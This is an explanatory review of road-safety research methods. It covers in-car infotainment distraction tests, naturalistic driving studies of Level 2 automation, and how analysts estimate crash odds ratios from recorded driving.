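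NHTSA also requires at least 85 per cent of drivers to stay under the 12-second total, so extended conversations with Gemini Live failed even though their average was lower. Monk and colleagues argue that what drivers do between glances matters too. They cite research suggesting that six seconds of watching the road is enough to rebuild awareness of the traffic. A limit based on those intervals might suit conversation better, but NHTSA has not proposed one. NHTSA (2016) proposed a second set of guidelines, for phones and other portable devices. It has not yet published the planned third set, for voice.

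### Screens and menus in 40 cars

Strayer and colleagues turned the 12-second total into a limit on the length of a task. If drivers can see the device only half the time, 12 seconds of looking takes 24 seconds. Video from the circle task supported the conversion, because drivers doing it looked away from the road about half the time. The team then combined everything into one score:

overall demand = average of cognitive, visual and self-rated demand × (task time in seconds ÷ 24)

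The average scores were as follows, where 1 means as demanding as the high-load tasks or, for time, 24 seconds:

| Task | Cognitive | Visual | Self-rated | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing audio | 1.21 | 1.22 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Calling and dialling | 1.13 | 1.04 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Text messaging | 1.19 | 1.02 | 0.83 | 1.28 |
| Entering a destination | 1.16 | 1.32 | 0.96 | 1.84 |

Mental load barely differed between the tasks. Choosing music slowed reactions at least as much as entering a destination did, and both slowed them more than the digit task. The tasks differed mainly in length. Entering a destination took about 40 seconds, during which a car at 25 mph travels almost 450 metres. The overall score for entering a destination was more than twice that of the high-load tasks.

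Rotary dials and writing pads between the front seats were the worst controls overall. Voice commands scored lower than touchscreens on all three measures of load but took longer, so the researchers ranked them as more demanding overall. That ranking depends on multiplying load by time, which is open to the same objection as NHTSA's total.

Overall, 12 cars were less demanding than the high-load tasks, 13 were about as demanding and 15 were more demanding. Strayer and colleagues recommend blocking more features while the car is moving and making the rest quicker to use. They acknowledge that easier or harder comparison tasks would have shifted every car's score without changing the order. The evidence that some cars are much more demanding than others is therefore stronger than the evidence that any particular car is too demanding.

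### Younger and older drivers

None of those 120 drivers was over 36. Cooper, Wheatley and colleagues (2020), in *Age-Related Differences in the Cognitive, Visual, and Temporal Demands*, used almost the same procedure with six cars from 2018. In each car they tested 24 drivers aged 21 to 36 and 24 aged 55 to 75. These were the averages:

| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Time to choose audio | 18.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
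| Time to call or dial | 17.7 seconds | 22.4 seconds |
| Time to handle a text message | 27.7 seconds | 33.8 seconds |
| Time to enter a destination | 31.4 seconds | 40.0 seconds |
| Reaction time, just driving | 0.53 seconds | 0.64 seconds |
| Reaction time, choosing audio | 0.78 seconds | 0.95 seconds |
| Lights noticed, just driving | 90% | 80% |
| Lights noticed, choosing audio | 59% | 29% |

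The missed lights are the most worrying result. Older drivers noticed slightly fewer lights than younger ones when only driving, but only half as many while choosing audio. When the controls were between the front seats, older drivers noticed 21 per cent of the lights. They described themselves as healthy and drove about as many hours a week as the younger group.

The earlier study's scale would have hidden part of this problem. Its formula, applied to the average reaction times here, gives choosing audio a cognitive score of 1.08 for younger drivers and 1.01 for older ones, as though the task were slightly easier for the older group. Older drivers' reactions slowed just as much during the digit task, so dividing by that task cancels out the difference. Cooper and colleagues reported the raw times instead. They recommend that testers prioritize older people, since a system that works for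 them should also work for younger drivers, while the reverse may not be true.

### How often drivers use each control

Cooper and colleagues describe their results as a measure of "distraction potential", because a very difficult system might distract hardly anyone if drivers stop using it. Those drivers might pick up their phones instead. Researchers need to know how often drivers use a control to judge how much it matters in practice.

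Harms, Auerbach and colleagues (2025), in *Frequently Used Vehicle Controls While Driving*, counted the controls that 30 Dutch drivers used on routes they knew well. Each drove once in their own car and once in an unfamiliar one, usually a 2014 Seat Toledo. An experimenter rode along and noted each control the driver used but set no tasks, so the study falls between a scripted experiment and a naturalistic one. Only one driver guessed the study's purpose, but four thought the experimenter's presence might have affected them.

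Across all the trips, drivers used a control about 81 times an hour, including the indicators 66 times. In their own cars, they adjusted the radio volume 2.7 times an hour, the sun visor and the temperature 1.7 times each, and the front wipers 1.6 times.

Suppose that changing the volume takes two seconds and entering a destination takes 40. A driver who changes the volume 2.7 times an hour spends 5.4 seconds an hour on it, while one who enters a destination once in ten hours of driving spends an average of four seconds an hour. Entering a destination may still be more dangerous each time, but a poor volume control would affect many more trips. Harms and colleagues have no actual figure for destination entry, because their drivers knew the way and the checklist did not include navigation.

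Poor design can make drivers repeat an easy task. In the Seat, some drivers could not work out how to set the wipers to an interval, so they triggered each wipe by hand, in one case 29 times in a single trip. NHTSA's guidelines exempt wiper operation as part of driving the car safely. Even without that exemption, each wipe would easily meet the limits, because they apply to one task at a time.

Automation can also add to the number of actions drivers perform. Only two of the 30 drivers had cars with Autopilot, but switching it on and off was among the ten most common actions in the study. Based on the published averages, each of those two drivers did so roughly a dozen times an hour. Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, based its 2026 protocol for controls partly on a decision tree that considers how often controls are used.

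### Wizard-of-Oz cars

In a Wizard-of-Oz car, a hidden person plays the part of the automation, so a carmaker can test a system that does not exist yet or is too unreliable for a stranger to use in traffic. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues used one in November 2024 to study a Level 3 system for traffic jams (*How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*). Their participants were eight assessors from the Dutch driving test authority, whose job includes training new examiners.

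Each assessor sat in the back of a Renault Espace, at a dummy steering wheel and pedals that copied the movements of the real ones. A board hid the front seats, and a television showed a live view of the road ahead. A professional driver in front did all the driving and, while the "automation" was on, stayed in lane and kept to 60 km/h or less.

An experimenter next to the assessor used a concealed keyboard to control the display, which turned blue when the system was active, orange for a non-urgent request to take over and red for an urgent one. The experimenter issued requests in situations such as the car ahead pulling far away or a tunnel coming up, and sometimes at random. To take over, the assessor pressed two buttons on the dummy wheel.

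The assessors spent an average of 73 minutes in this part of the experiment. Together they received 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent requests, and took over another 43 times without being asked, often because the car was moving too slowly or had left a large gap. When a request came, they tended to press the buttons first and look for the reason afterwards. They also kept watching the traffic, although a Level 3 system would have allowed them to look away. Bazilinskyy and colleagues conclude that these experts treated Level 3 as if it were Level 2, which blurs the distinction between the two.

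The instructions weaken that conclusion because they gave the assessors good reasons to keep watching the road. The researchers had told them that their primary task was to monitor the system, and had asked them to describe aloud what they noticed. The assessors also knew that the system was simulated.

The number of takeovers is also an unreliable guide to real use, because it depended partly on which experimenter ran the session. One issued non-urgent takeover requests relatively often, while the other three more often let a situation develop, such as a growing gap, and the assessors then stepped in unprompted. The hidden driver kept control of the car even after a takeover, so the study cannot show how well the assessors would have steered or braked. It is more useful for learning what drivers want from such a system, such as an explanation of why it is handing back control.

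### Choice, risk and consent

The Utah drivers, like those in Bowie, could not choose when to begin a task. Strayer and colleagues accept that this complicates the link between their scores and crash risk, but they doubt that drivers are good at choosing safe moments. The Utah drivers rated entering a destination as only slightly more demanding than choosing audio, although it took more than twice as long. These ratings are weak evidence of poor judgement, because the questionnaire covered effort and time pressure, not the length of the task.

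The Dutch drivers showed some signs of caution in the unfamiliar car. Excluding indicators and wipers, they used 9.4 controls an hour in that car and 12.1 in their own, though the difference could be due to chance. However, they were less cautious in adjusting the unfamiliar car's seat and mirrors while driving.

With 24 people per car, a team can detect large differences between tasks but not differences in crash rates. It also cannot stage an emergency, so drivers respond to the vibrations and lights instead, and these signals are themselves distracting. Stojmenova and Sodnik (2018), in *Detection-Response Task*, call this the method's biggest disadvantage, because responding to the signals affects both driving and task times.

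Ethics boards approved the Utah, Bowie and Dutch studies, and the participants consented, but the pedestrians and other drivers around them did not. Cooper and colleagues' older drivers were on a residential street when they missed seven out of ten lights. The best defence of these studies is that people already use these features in cars on sale, and that the results could persuade carmakers to remove the worst of them. This defence works for choosing a radio station but is weaker for the artificial high-load tasks, which nobody does on an ordinary trip. When the Bowie participants were asked whether they would do the arithmetic and memory task while driving, their median answer was 2.5 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

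Researchers take precautions. The Utah teams checked official driving records and required everyone to pass a short defensive-driving course. They told participants to put driving first, and the researcher in the passenger seat watched for danger. In the study of older drivers, the researcher set no tasks near junctions or roadworks and stopped a task if something unexpected happened. The Dutch Wizard-of-Oz team gave other road users the most protection, since a slow or mistaken response from an assessor could not affect the car, and the professional driver was told to abandon the script if a situation became risky.

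Some of these precautions also affect the results. Cooper and colleagues excluded anyone with a recent accident, so their drivers were probably safer than average, and other people of the same age might miss even more.

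## How a naturalistic driving study is run and what it costs

To learn when and on which roads people choose to use a feature, researchers have to record ordinary trips without riding along. NHTSA is now funding such a study of Level 2 systems.

Fincannon and Weaver's *Field Data Collection with Consumer Available Driver Support Systems* describes a plan for a study of 144 drivers, 48 each in Seattle, Denver and the Washington, DC, area. Each city should have eight drivers of each of six models: the Ford Mach-E, Tesla Model 3, Honda CR-V, Kia Sportage, Subaru Outback and Toyota Corolla Cross. Drivers enrol for six months, which the researchers may extend by 12 months.

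The study is still under way. NHTSA placed its order with Virginia Tech on 28 September 2022, according to Starbridge, a company that tracks government purchasing. Virginia Tech was recruiting drivers in the Washington area by March 2024, according to Virginia Tech Transportation Institute's *Seeking Northern Virginia and Washington, D.C., area drivers for a research study* (2024). Fincannon and Weaver report that data collection has started in all three cities. Virginia Tech Transportation Institute's *Daisy Research Study*, a recruitment page that lists the same sponsor, models and cities, still carried an invitation to drivers in January 2026. Anyone who joined that month and stayed for 18 months would finish in July 2027, so complete results are unlikely before then.

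### Choosing drivers and cars

The Daisy study uses people's own cars. For NHTSA's previous Level 2 study, *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, researchers lent ten cars to 120 drivers for four weeks each. The drivers covered 216,585 miles, about 1,800 each, and had both steering and speed control switched on for about a third of that distance.

Lending cars saves money because one set of equipment serves a dozen drivers, and it lets researchers give everyone the same model. But the drivers spend part of a short loan learning an unfamiliar car. People who drive their own cars already know them, and over 18 months they will drive them in every season. They also chose those cars, so if Tesla owners look away from the road more than Subaru owners, the cause could be the Tesla's software or the kind of person who buys a Tesla.

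Fincannon and Weaver expect that requiring particular model years and Level 2 use could make recruitment difficult. A study that recruits only people who use Level 2 also cannot show how many owners never switch it on.

If all 144 drivers stay for 18 months and drive 10,000 miles a year, the study would cover 2.16 million miles. By the Transportation Research Board's count, SHRP 2 recorded about one near-crash every 13,000 miles. At that rate the new study would record about 170, or 28 for each model. If drivers again use Level 2 for a third of their miles, and near-crashes are as common then as at other times, about nine per model would occur with the system on. That is too few to tell which of the six models is safest. The study is better suited to questions about behaviour that happens on every trip, such as when drivers switch the system on and where they look.

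### Cameras, power and upload

Fincannon and Weaver's equipment includes a front camera in a pod on the windscreen and a camera that tracks the driver's face. Other cameras point over the driver's shoulder, at the instrument panel, to the side and to the rear. The view of the instrument panel matters because a car may not give researchers a usable signal that Level 2 is on. In an earlier project, described in Safe-D's *Characterizing Level 2 Automation in a Naturalistic Driving Fleet*, Virginia Tech planned to use image-recognition software on dashboard video to detect when drivers switched the features on and off.

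To install a recorder, technicians have to run wires through narrow channels behind tight panels and find a steady power supply. In an older car, the recorder detects the start of a trip when the driver turns the key. The start is harder to detect in many newer cars, which stop the engine at traffic lights, and in electric cars, which have no engine to start. A recorder that misreads the car's state could miss the beginning of a trip or drain the battery.

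The study's equipment can also interfere with the car's sensors. A misplaced camera can block one of the carmaker's, and the infrared light from the study's face camera can interfere with factory driver monitoring systems, some of which also use infrared. This could alter the attention warnings that the researchers want to study, so technicians need to check the car's systems after each installation.

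The recorder sends its data over a 4G connection. Fincannon and Weaver compare video at four and eight megabits per second, and favour a high rate for the front camera to avoid a grainy picture. At eight megabits, an hour of video from one camera takes up 3.6 gigabytes, so a person who drives an hour a day would produce more than 100 gigabytes a month from that camera alone. The recorder therefore stores video until it can send it, and a backup battery lets it continue uploading after recording stops. Researchers can reorder the uploads, for instance to see a suspected crash first.

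Some data will be missing even when all the equipment works. Beale and Ali could calculate lane position in SHRP 2 only when software had found the lane markings. Snow and worn paint can hide the markings, so the lane-position data would leave out some of the roads where staying in lane is hardest.

### Finding the moments that matter

SHRP 2 produced about a million hours of video and sensor data, according to the Transportation Pooled Fund. One person watching 2,000 hours a year would need 500 years to see it all. Researchers therefore search the sensor data with rules called triggers, which the 100-Car team used to find hard braking. A swerve appears as a sudden change in yaw rate (how fast the car rotates), often followed by a rotation the other way.

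If a trigger gave one false alarm every 100 miles, and there was one near-crash every 13,000 miles, staff would discard about 130 clips for each real near-crash. A stricter threshold saves work but misses milder events. No braking rule will detect a driver who looks at a screen, drifts out of the lane and drifts back without noticing.

Partial automation complicates triggers further because the car may brake hard by itself, and the sensors record the same deceleration whether it prevented a crash or braked for a shadow. Drivers in the Daisy study can also mark an event by pressing an "incident" button, but they have to notice the event and be willing to report it.

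### Coding the video

Trained staff, usually called coders, watch each clip and record whether the driver held a phone, where the driver looked and what other road users did. They also code a baseline sample of uneventful driving, which analysts need to estimate risk.

Coding rules reflect judgements about safety. NHTSA's *Drivers' Knowledge/Correct Use of New Technology Features in Passenger Vehicles* (2022), a plan for a separate Level 2 study, would have coders mark as risky any look away from the road longer than two seconds, or any time with hands off the wheel. Video doesn't show whether a driver who took their hands off the wheel thought this was allowed. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the US carmakers' association, wanted NHTSA to take care in classifying such behaviour. NHTSA replied that it would first train drivers to use the system, so that risky acts would be less likely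 to result from misunderstanding.

Two coders may also disagree about the same clip. Simple percentage agreement is misleading when a behaviour is rare, because two people who nearly always answer "no phone" will agree most of the time by luck. Researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

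Suppose two coders watch 100 clips, each reports a phone in ten of them, and they agree on 90 clips. They would agree on 82 per cent by chance, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or 0.44. The raw agreement is high mostly because neither coder saw a phone in 85 of the clips. They agree on only five of the 15 clips in which at least one of them saw a phone.

Vision-language models, which take in images and produce text, could make coding video far cheaper, but results so far suggest that their output still needs human checking. In *Vision-language Models for Driver Monitoring Systems*, Lerch, Mulugurthi and colleagues (2026) tested three models and found that none could reliably produce accurate, fine-grained descriptions of what drivers were doing. Training a model on detailed descriptions raised its score from 66 to 76. A language model helped to assign these scores, so they are not percentages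 of actions identified correctly. The training descriptions came from Drive&Act, a set of driving-simulator recordings, though Lerch and colleagues report that the trained model also did well on a second set of driver videos.

Coding a near-crash requires video of both the road and the driver. *Toward Automatic Safe Driving Instruction* (2025) reported that the ability of language models to give safety instruction from synchronised video of the two was unexplored. Even tests that use only road video rely on human checking. For *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?* (2026), researchers used a keyword system to sort written descriptions of driving into 108 scenarios, then checked every scenario against the original videos.

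These models are improving quickly, and a project could already use one to sort clips before a person looks at them. The danger is systematic error. If a model misses more phones at night, an analyst could conclude that people use their phones less after dark. To catch such errors, human coders would need to check a random sample of clips, including those in which the model found nothing.

### Switching a feature off and on

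The Daisy drivers already have Level 2 systems and use them when they like. The researchers can compare miles with the system on and miles with it off, but drivers tend to use it on easier roads, which biases the comparison. An on-off design avoids much of this bias. Researchers disable a feature for a first period, enable it for a second, and compare the two.

Under NHTSA's 2022 plan, researchers would lend the same vehicle model to 180 people around Blacksburg, Virginia, with 60 aged 18 to 25, 60 aged 35 to 55 and 60 aged 70 or over. Everyone would drive for two weeks without Level 2 automation and then for four weeks with it available. Anyone who had used adaptive cruise control or lane-keeping systems five or more times could not take part.

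The right comparison is between the two whole periods. Drivers still decide when to use the system in the second period, so comparing only the miles on which they used it would bring back the original problem. Including the other miles makes the measured effect smaller. If drivers use Level 2 for a third of their miles and it halves near-crashes on those miles, total near-crashes fall by only about 17 per cent, assuming they would otherwise be spread evenly across all miles.

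The order of the periods also matters, because drivers get used to the car and the weather changes, and either can look like an effect of the feature. Researchers could give half the drivers the feature first, but habits learned with it might persist into the period without it. They could also leave the feature off throughout for a separate group, but that requires more drivers.

The carmakers' association objected that up to two hours of instruction was far more than a dealer gives a customer. NHTSA agreed but said it wanted to avoid errors caused by misunderstanding. The results would therefore describe unusually well-informed drivers. The Texas Department of Transportation thought four weeks might be too short. NHTSA answered that it was interested in the first weeks, when people are most likely to look for advice. That is a good reason for the design, but a four-week study can't show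 whether drivers become careless after six months.

The Integrated Vehicle-Based Safety Systems (IVBSS) programme, a US test of crash warnings, used the on-off design on cars that the researchers lent to drivers. The University of Michigan planned the test with 16 cars and ten commercial trucks, and *Integrated Vehicle-Based Safety Systems (IVBSS) Light Vehicle Platform Field Operational Test* (Sayer, LeBlanc and colleagues, 2009) set out the analysis for the cars. 108 people drove the cars for 12 days with the warnings off and 28 days with them on. The Michigan team later reported that lane departures fell from 14.6 to 7.6 per 100 miles. But drivers spent slightly more time following closely, and the warnings did not clearly reduce conflicts with the vehicle ahead.

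euroFOT, a European project that ended in 2012, applied the approach to about 1,000 cars and trucks. It estimated that adaptive cruise control together with forward collision warning could prevent up to 5.7 per cent of injury crashes on motorways. The researchers derived this from changes in driving, such as less hard braking and fewer very short gaps, because they had too few crashes to compare directly. The estimate therefore depends on how well those measures predict crashes. It also covers the two features as a package, so it does not show what either would achieve alone.

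### Testing cars that customers cannot buy

Researchers cannot lend a prototype Level 3 car to a family for six months. L3Pilot, a European project that ran from 2017 to 2021, kept the recordings and the comparison with manual driving used in naturalistic studies, but trained safety drivers did much of the driving. When ordinary people took part, a professional was generally there to intervene. The teams drove about 400,000 kilometres on motorways, roughly half of it automated and half manual.

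To keep its raw data from competitors, each carmaker processed its own recordings into a common format and shared only agreed measures. Results from different prototypes could then be pooled, but outsiders could not re-examine the original video.

Hi-Drive, which followed in 2021, focused on conditions where automation stops working, such as tunnels or poor weather. It tested whether added technology, such as more precise positioning or radio links with other vehicles and the roadside, could keep a system running for longer. It therefore mainly compared automation with and without that technology.

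Both projects produced evidence on how automated cars behave in real traffic, but much weaker evidence on what owners will do in them. A safety driver is paid to pay attention, and a volunteer with a professional in the next seat is unlikely to fall asleep or climb into the back.

### What it costs

The clearest cost figure covers only analysis. Safe-D, a university research centre, lists a total of $870,000 for the dashboard video project, which ran from August 2019 to August 2021. Safe-D provided $370,000 and NSTSCE, another Virginia Tech research centre, provided $500,000. The money paid for identifying when drivers used Level 2 and studying the patterns. The total excludes the cost of equipping cars and recruiting drivers, because a separate effort collected the recordings.

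Payments to drivers are small by comparison. At $1,100 each, 144 Daisy drivers would receive at most $158,400 for the first six months. NHTSA's 2022 plan offered 180 people $450 each, or $81,000 in total. Each participant would spend more than ten hours on briefings, set drives and other tasks, so the payment comes to about $43 an hour, part of which covers fuel.

Starbridge's listing for NHTSA's Daisy study order shows no price. Federal Compass, another company that tracks government contracts, puts spending commitments at $27.3 million for all orders under what appears to be the parent contract. If all of that had gone to the study, it would have cost about $190,000 per driver, but the real figure is probably well below this because the contract also covers other work.

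euroFOT had a budget of about €22 million, which works out at roughly €22,000 per vehicle. This average hides large differences, because some vehicles carried several cameras and others only a simple data recorder.

Much of the expense is staff time. At a hypothetical but modest rate of $30 an hour for coders, watching all of the SHRP 2 video once would cost $30 million. Good triggers and reliable automatic coding could save far more than cheaper cameras.

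Studies can avoid installing equipment in cars by using phones instead. PolicyRisk's *Feds Want Data on First-Year Young Drivers* describes a planned US study that would record new drivers for 12 months. Participants with only a phone app would have a 30-minute first session and a two-minute final session, and would receive $220. Those who also had equipment in the car would have a first session of 4.5 hours and a final session of about four hours, and would receive $340. Installation and removal would add about eight hours per person.

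The phones in that study record location and movement, so they can detect hard braking but cannot show that the driver was looking at a screen. NHTSA has sought a direct comparison of the two methods in *Telematics Technology and Distracted Driving*.

Using data that cars already collect may be cheaper still. NHTSA's *Field Study of Light Vehicle Advanced Driving Assistance System (ADAS)* concludes that recording with a production car's own equipment is a viable way to study these systems on a large scale. But this method depends on cooperation from carmakers, who have an interest in the results.

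### Who volunteers, and whether cameras change them

Researchers often deliberately oversample some groups. According to a consent form for SHRP 2 that the National Academies published, about 370 of up to 3,300 participants (11 per cent) would be minors, far above their share of licensed drivers in the US. Analysts can correct for this by giving each minor less weight in an overall estimate.

Researchers cannot easily correct for differences between people who agree to take part and people who decline. NHTSA expected only 200 of the 1,000 people screened for its 2022 plan to be both eligible and interested. People who decline a camera in the car may be more private, or they may drive in ways they would rather not have recorded. If they take more risks than volunteers do, a study will understate how common those risks are. A comparison between two features could still be sound if volunteers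 and those who decline respond to the features in the same way.

The 100-Car Study recorded drowsy, impaired and aggressive driving, so cameras do not suppress all bad behaviour, but it could not show how much more there would have been without them. Researchers can check for this effect by comparing the first weeks of recording with later ones, assuming that people gradually forget the cameras. The Daisy study suits this comparison because its drivers already know their cars. If they start to look away more after a month, they have more likely grown used to the cameras than to the automation.

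In NHTSA's 2022 plan, the effect of Level 2 would be hard to separate from the effect of drivers getting used to the cameras. Drivers would be most aware of the cameras during the first two weeks, when Level 2 was off. If they relaxed in the third week, Level 2 would appear to have made them less careful.

### Cars and software that age

More than three years passed between NHTSA's order in 2022 and the recruitment page of January 2026. The plan lists mostly 2023 cars, so some will be four years old by the time the last drivers finish. Tesla also updates Full Self-Driving over the air, so one driver could use several versions in 18 months. Unless the researchers record the software version on every trip, they may mistake the effect of an update for a change in the driver's behavior.

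Researchers still use older recordings because newer ones are scarce. Kefauver (2026), in *Assessment in Specific SAE Level 2-equipped Vehicle Crash-imminent Scenarios*, chose situations for track tests using crash reports, SHRP 2 data from 2010 to 2013, and a Virginia Tech collection from 2019 to 2023. The Virginia Tech collection contained 157 crashes and near-crashes in cars capable of Level 2. One of the chosen situations was a stationary car that appears when the vehicle ahead changes lanes. Old data are adequate for choosing such situations because the hazard has not changed.

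Virginia Tech paid for the newer data collection itself. *VTTI L2 Naturalistic Driving Study* explains that recent data is essential because driver assistance varies widely between makes and models and keeps changing. A study that adds a few new cars every year might keep up with these changes better than one that chooses all its cars at the start, although it would have fewer drivers for each version of a system.

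### Consent, passengers and access to data

Volunteers need to understand what they are agreeing to, which is difficult to explain briefly. Specialists who reviewed the SHRP 2 consent form concluded that it lacked information and was too long. The National Academies record that every reviewer added more material than they removed. The group settled on a short summary sheet and a video to accompany the full form.

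Daisy volunteers discuss the form with a researcher by video call and can leave at any time without penalty. The institute encrypts the recordings, stores names separately from driving data, and labels each person with a number. Nobody watches the recordings live. A Certificate of Confidentiality from the US National Institutes of Health legally protects the researchers from demands to identify participants, for example in a lawsuit.

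According to the National Academies, some SHRP 2 drivers asked for their data, typically to show the authorities or an insurer that they had not caused an incident. Ethics boards had to consider these requests. Released video may help the participant, but it can also show another driver who never agreed to take part.

Passengers are in a similar position. SHRP 2 limited the problem by taking only occasional still images of the whole cabin and blurring them permanently. Daisy's equipment records no sound unless the driver presses the incident button, which turns on the microphone for 30 seconds. This protects conversations but limits what the study can show about voice assistants, because a researcher who sees a driver's lips move cannot easily tell whether the driver is talking to the car, someone on the phone or a child in the back seat.

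Researchers cannot make the video anonymous without losing much of its value, because blurring the face also hides where the driver is looking. Location data can also identify a driver, since a car that stops at the same address every night is probably at its owner's home. One solution is to keep the raw data secure and publish only summaries. Beale and Ali worked with SHRP 2 trips on Virginia Tech's storage and published online tables of miles driven by road type, sex and five-year age band.

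Summaries are safe to share, but researchers can use them to answer only the questions their authors anticipated. NHTSA wants outside researchers to be able to use the new Level 2 data as well. According to Fincannon and Weaver, this still requires building a system to host the data and finding ways to protect drivers' identities and carmakers' confidential information.

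## Estimating crash risk from recordings of ordinary driving

Once coders have labelled the video, analysts can estimate whether a behaviour is associated with a higher risk of crashing. They compare how often it appears in event clips, which show the seconds around a crash or near-crash, with how often it appears in the baseline sample of uneventful driving. A behaviour that is much more common in the event clips may be dangerous, or drivers may do it more in dangerous places.

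### The odds ratio

Analysts usually report the comparison as an odds ratio. In this invented example, coders look for one secondary task, meaning anything the driver does besides driving:

| | Task | No task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event clips | 12 | 88 | 100 |
| Baseline clips | 60 | 1,940 | 2,000 |

The odds ratio is the odds of the task in event clips divided by its odds in baseline clips:

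odds ratio = (12 ÷ 88) ÷ (60 ÷ 1,940) = 4.4

An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the task was equally common in both kinds of clip. The odds ratio does not depend on how many baseline clips the researchers choose to code, but the percentage of task clips that ended in a crash or near-crash does. Here that figure is 17 per cent (12 of 72 clips). If the researchers had coded 4,000 baseline clips and found the task at the same rate, it would have been 9 per cent.

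To allow for chance, analysts work with the logarithm of the odds ratio, whose standard error depends on the four counts:

standard error = √(1/12 + 1/88 + 1/60 + 1/1,940) = 0.33

Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back gives a 95 per cent interval of about 2.3 to 8.5. Most of that uncertainty comes from the smallest count, the 12 event clips with the task. Coding thousands more baseline clips would barely narrow the interval. Researchers add near-crashes to crashes because having more events does narrow it.

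An odds ratio is close to a risk ratio when the outcome is rare, below about 5 per cent according to the National Academies. A crash or near-crash in any given six seconds of driving is far rarer than that. If the baseline clips fairly represent ordinary driving, the task therefore goes with about 4.4 times the risk. Analysts can also estimate the share of events attributable to the task:

attributable share = 0.12 × (4.4 − 1) ÷ 4.4 = 0.09

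So about 9 per cent of the events would not have happened without the task, assuming the task causes the extra risk and the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio. A much more dangerous task could account for fewer events if drivers rarely did it.

### How the baseline sample changes the answer

Suppose the analysts in the example had drawn their baseline clips only from motorways, where drivers did the task half as often. They would have found the task in 30 clips instead of 60, and the odds ratio would have been about 9 with the same crashes.

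SHRP 2's researchers aimed for 20,000 randomly chosen baseline clips. Each driver supplied at least one, and those who spent more time driving above 5 mph supplied more. Other studies have sampled by miles driven instead of time. An hour in city traffic at 15 mph counts as much as an hour on a highway at 60 mph in a sample based on time, but only a quarter as much in one based on distance. If city drivers text more, a sample based on distance will contain less texting than one based on time and give texting a higher odds ratio.

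SHRP 2 also excluded baseline clips in which the car stayed below 5 mph for more than two seconds, but it did not apply this rule to crashes. If a driver texting at a red light were hit from behind, the crash would be counted, but the many drivers who text at red lights without incident would be missing from the baseline. Texting would therefore look more dangerous than it is. Young (2017), in *Talking on a Wireless Cellular Device While Driving*, recommends applying the same speed rule to crashes and baseline clips.

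Analysts must also decide what to compare the task with. The main analysis of SHRP 2 crashes compared clips containing a given task with "model driving", in which the driver was doing no secondary task, but the clips containing the task could include other tasks too. Young's *Removing Biases from Crash Odds Ratio Estimates of Secondary Tasks* (2017) gives the original odds ratio for hand-held phone conversation as 2.2, with an interval of 1.6 to 3.1. The driver was also doing something else in 18 of the 34 crashes with a conversation (53 per cent), compared with 15 per cent of the baseline clips with a conversation.

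Young's counts allow two fairer comparisons. Leaving out the clips with additional tasks gives an odds ratio of about 1.2. Keeping them, but also allowing other tasks in the comparison clips, gives about 1.3. Both intervals include 1. The first comparison applies if a driver who puts the phone down would do nothing else, and the second if the driver might start another task, such as eating.

### Risk estimates for tasks done by hand and eye

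The clearest results concern tasks that take a driver's hands and eyes off driving. *Distracted driving and risk of road crashes among novice and experienced drivers* (2014), by Klauer, Guo and colleagues, combined recordings of 42 newly licensed teenagers with those of the 109 primary drivers in the 100-Car Study. The teenagers had 167 crashes and near-crashes and the adults had 518. The table gives odds ratios with 95 per cent intervals. Except for dialling, the adult figures come from slides by Klauer and colleagues. The slides' figures for the teenagers differ slightly from the published ones.

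| Task | Novice drivers | Experienced drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Dialling a phone | 8.3 (2.8–24.4) | 2.5 (1.4–4.5) |
| Reaching for a phone | 7.1 (2.6–18.8) | 1.4 (0.3–6.1) |
| Reaching for another object | 8.0 (3.7–17.5) | 1.2 (0.6–2.3) |
| Texting | 3.9 (1.6–9.3) | Not assessed |
| Looking at a roadside object | 3.9 (1.7–8.8) | 0.7 (0.4–1.2) |
| Eating | 3.0 (1.3–6.9) | 1.3 (0.7–2.1) |

Dialling was the only task in the table that clearly raised the risk for experienced drivers. The other tasks may also have raised it, since the interval for reaching for a phone runs from a large reduction in risk to a sixfold increase. Dialling appears more dangerous for novices than for experienced drivers, but the two intervals overlap, so the difference is not certain. The teenagers also did more high-risk tasks over the months, while the adults did not.

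SHRP 2 recorded enough crashes for researchers to analyse them without adding near-crashes. Dingus, Guo and Hankey (2016) used 905 crashes in *Driver crash risk factors and prevalence evaluation using naturalistic driving data*. According to the AAA Foundation's *Prevalence of Drowsy-Driving Crashes*, this count excludes 628 low-risk tyre strikes. Including them brings the total to 1,533, close to the Transportation Research Board's count of 1,541, so tyre strikes probably explain much of the disagreement over how many crashes SHRP 2 recorded.

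Dingus and colleagues estimated an odds ratio of 3.6 for using a hand-held phone, 6.1 for texting and 12.2 for dialling. Distraction of any kind doubled the risk. A co-author reports in TheScienceBreaker's *Distractions and emotions key factors in vehicle collisions* that drivers were distracted more than half the time.

Distraction was present in 68 per cent of the crashes but caused only some of them. With a doubled risk, the formula above gives an attributable share of 0.68 × (2 − 1) ÷ 2, or 34 per cent of all crashes. If the odds ratio is right, the other half of the distracted drivers who crashed would have crashed anyway. The paper also found driver error, impairment, fatigue or distraction in almost 90 per cent of crashes, but these factors did not necessarily cause all of those crashes.

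"Model driving" also includes driving with errors. Young found driver errors, such as going too fast for the conditions, in 60 per cent of the crash clips with no secondary task and 8 per cent of the matching baseline clips. Young reports in *Adjusted Crash Odds Ratio Estimates of Driver Behavior Errors* that the original analysis gave speeding an odds ratio of 12.8, with an interval of 10.1 to 16.2. Hindsight may account for some of that figure, since a coder who knows that a car is about to crash may be quicker to judge that it was going too fast.

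### Glances before rear-end crashes

Looking away from the road explains much of the danger of these tasks. In Klauer and colleagues' slides, young drivers' risk was 1.7 times as high when their longest glance away exceeded one second as when it did not. The ratio was 3.8 for glances over two seconds and 6.0 for glances over three.

Victor, Dozza and colleagues (2015), in *Analysis of Naturalistic Driving Study Data*, studied which glances come before a rear-end crash. They used SHRP 2 crashes and near-crashes in which the driver closed on a vehicle ahead, and matched each one with a baseline clip from the same driver. Texting had an odds ratio of 5.6 (interval 2.2 to 14.5), and the wider category of handling portable electronics had an odds ratio of 2.7 (1.4 to 5.2). They examined more than 50 activities, but most were too rare for a clear result.

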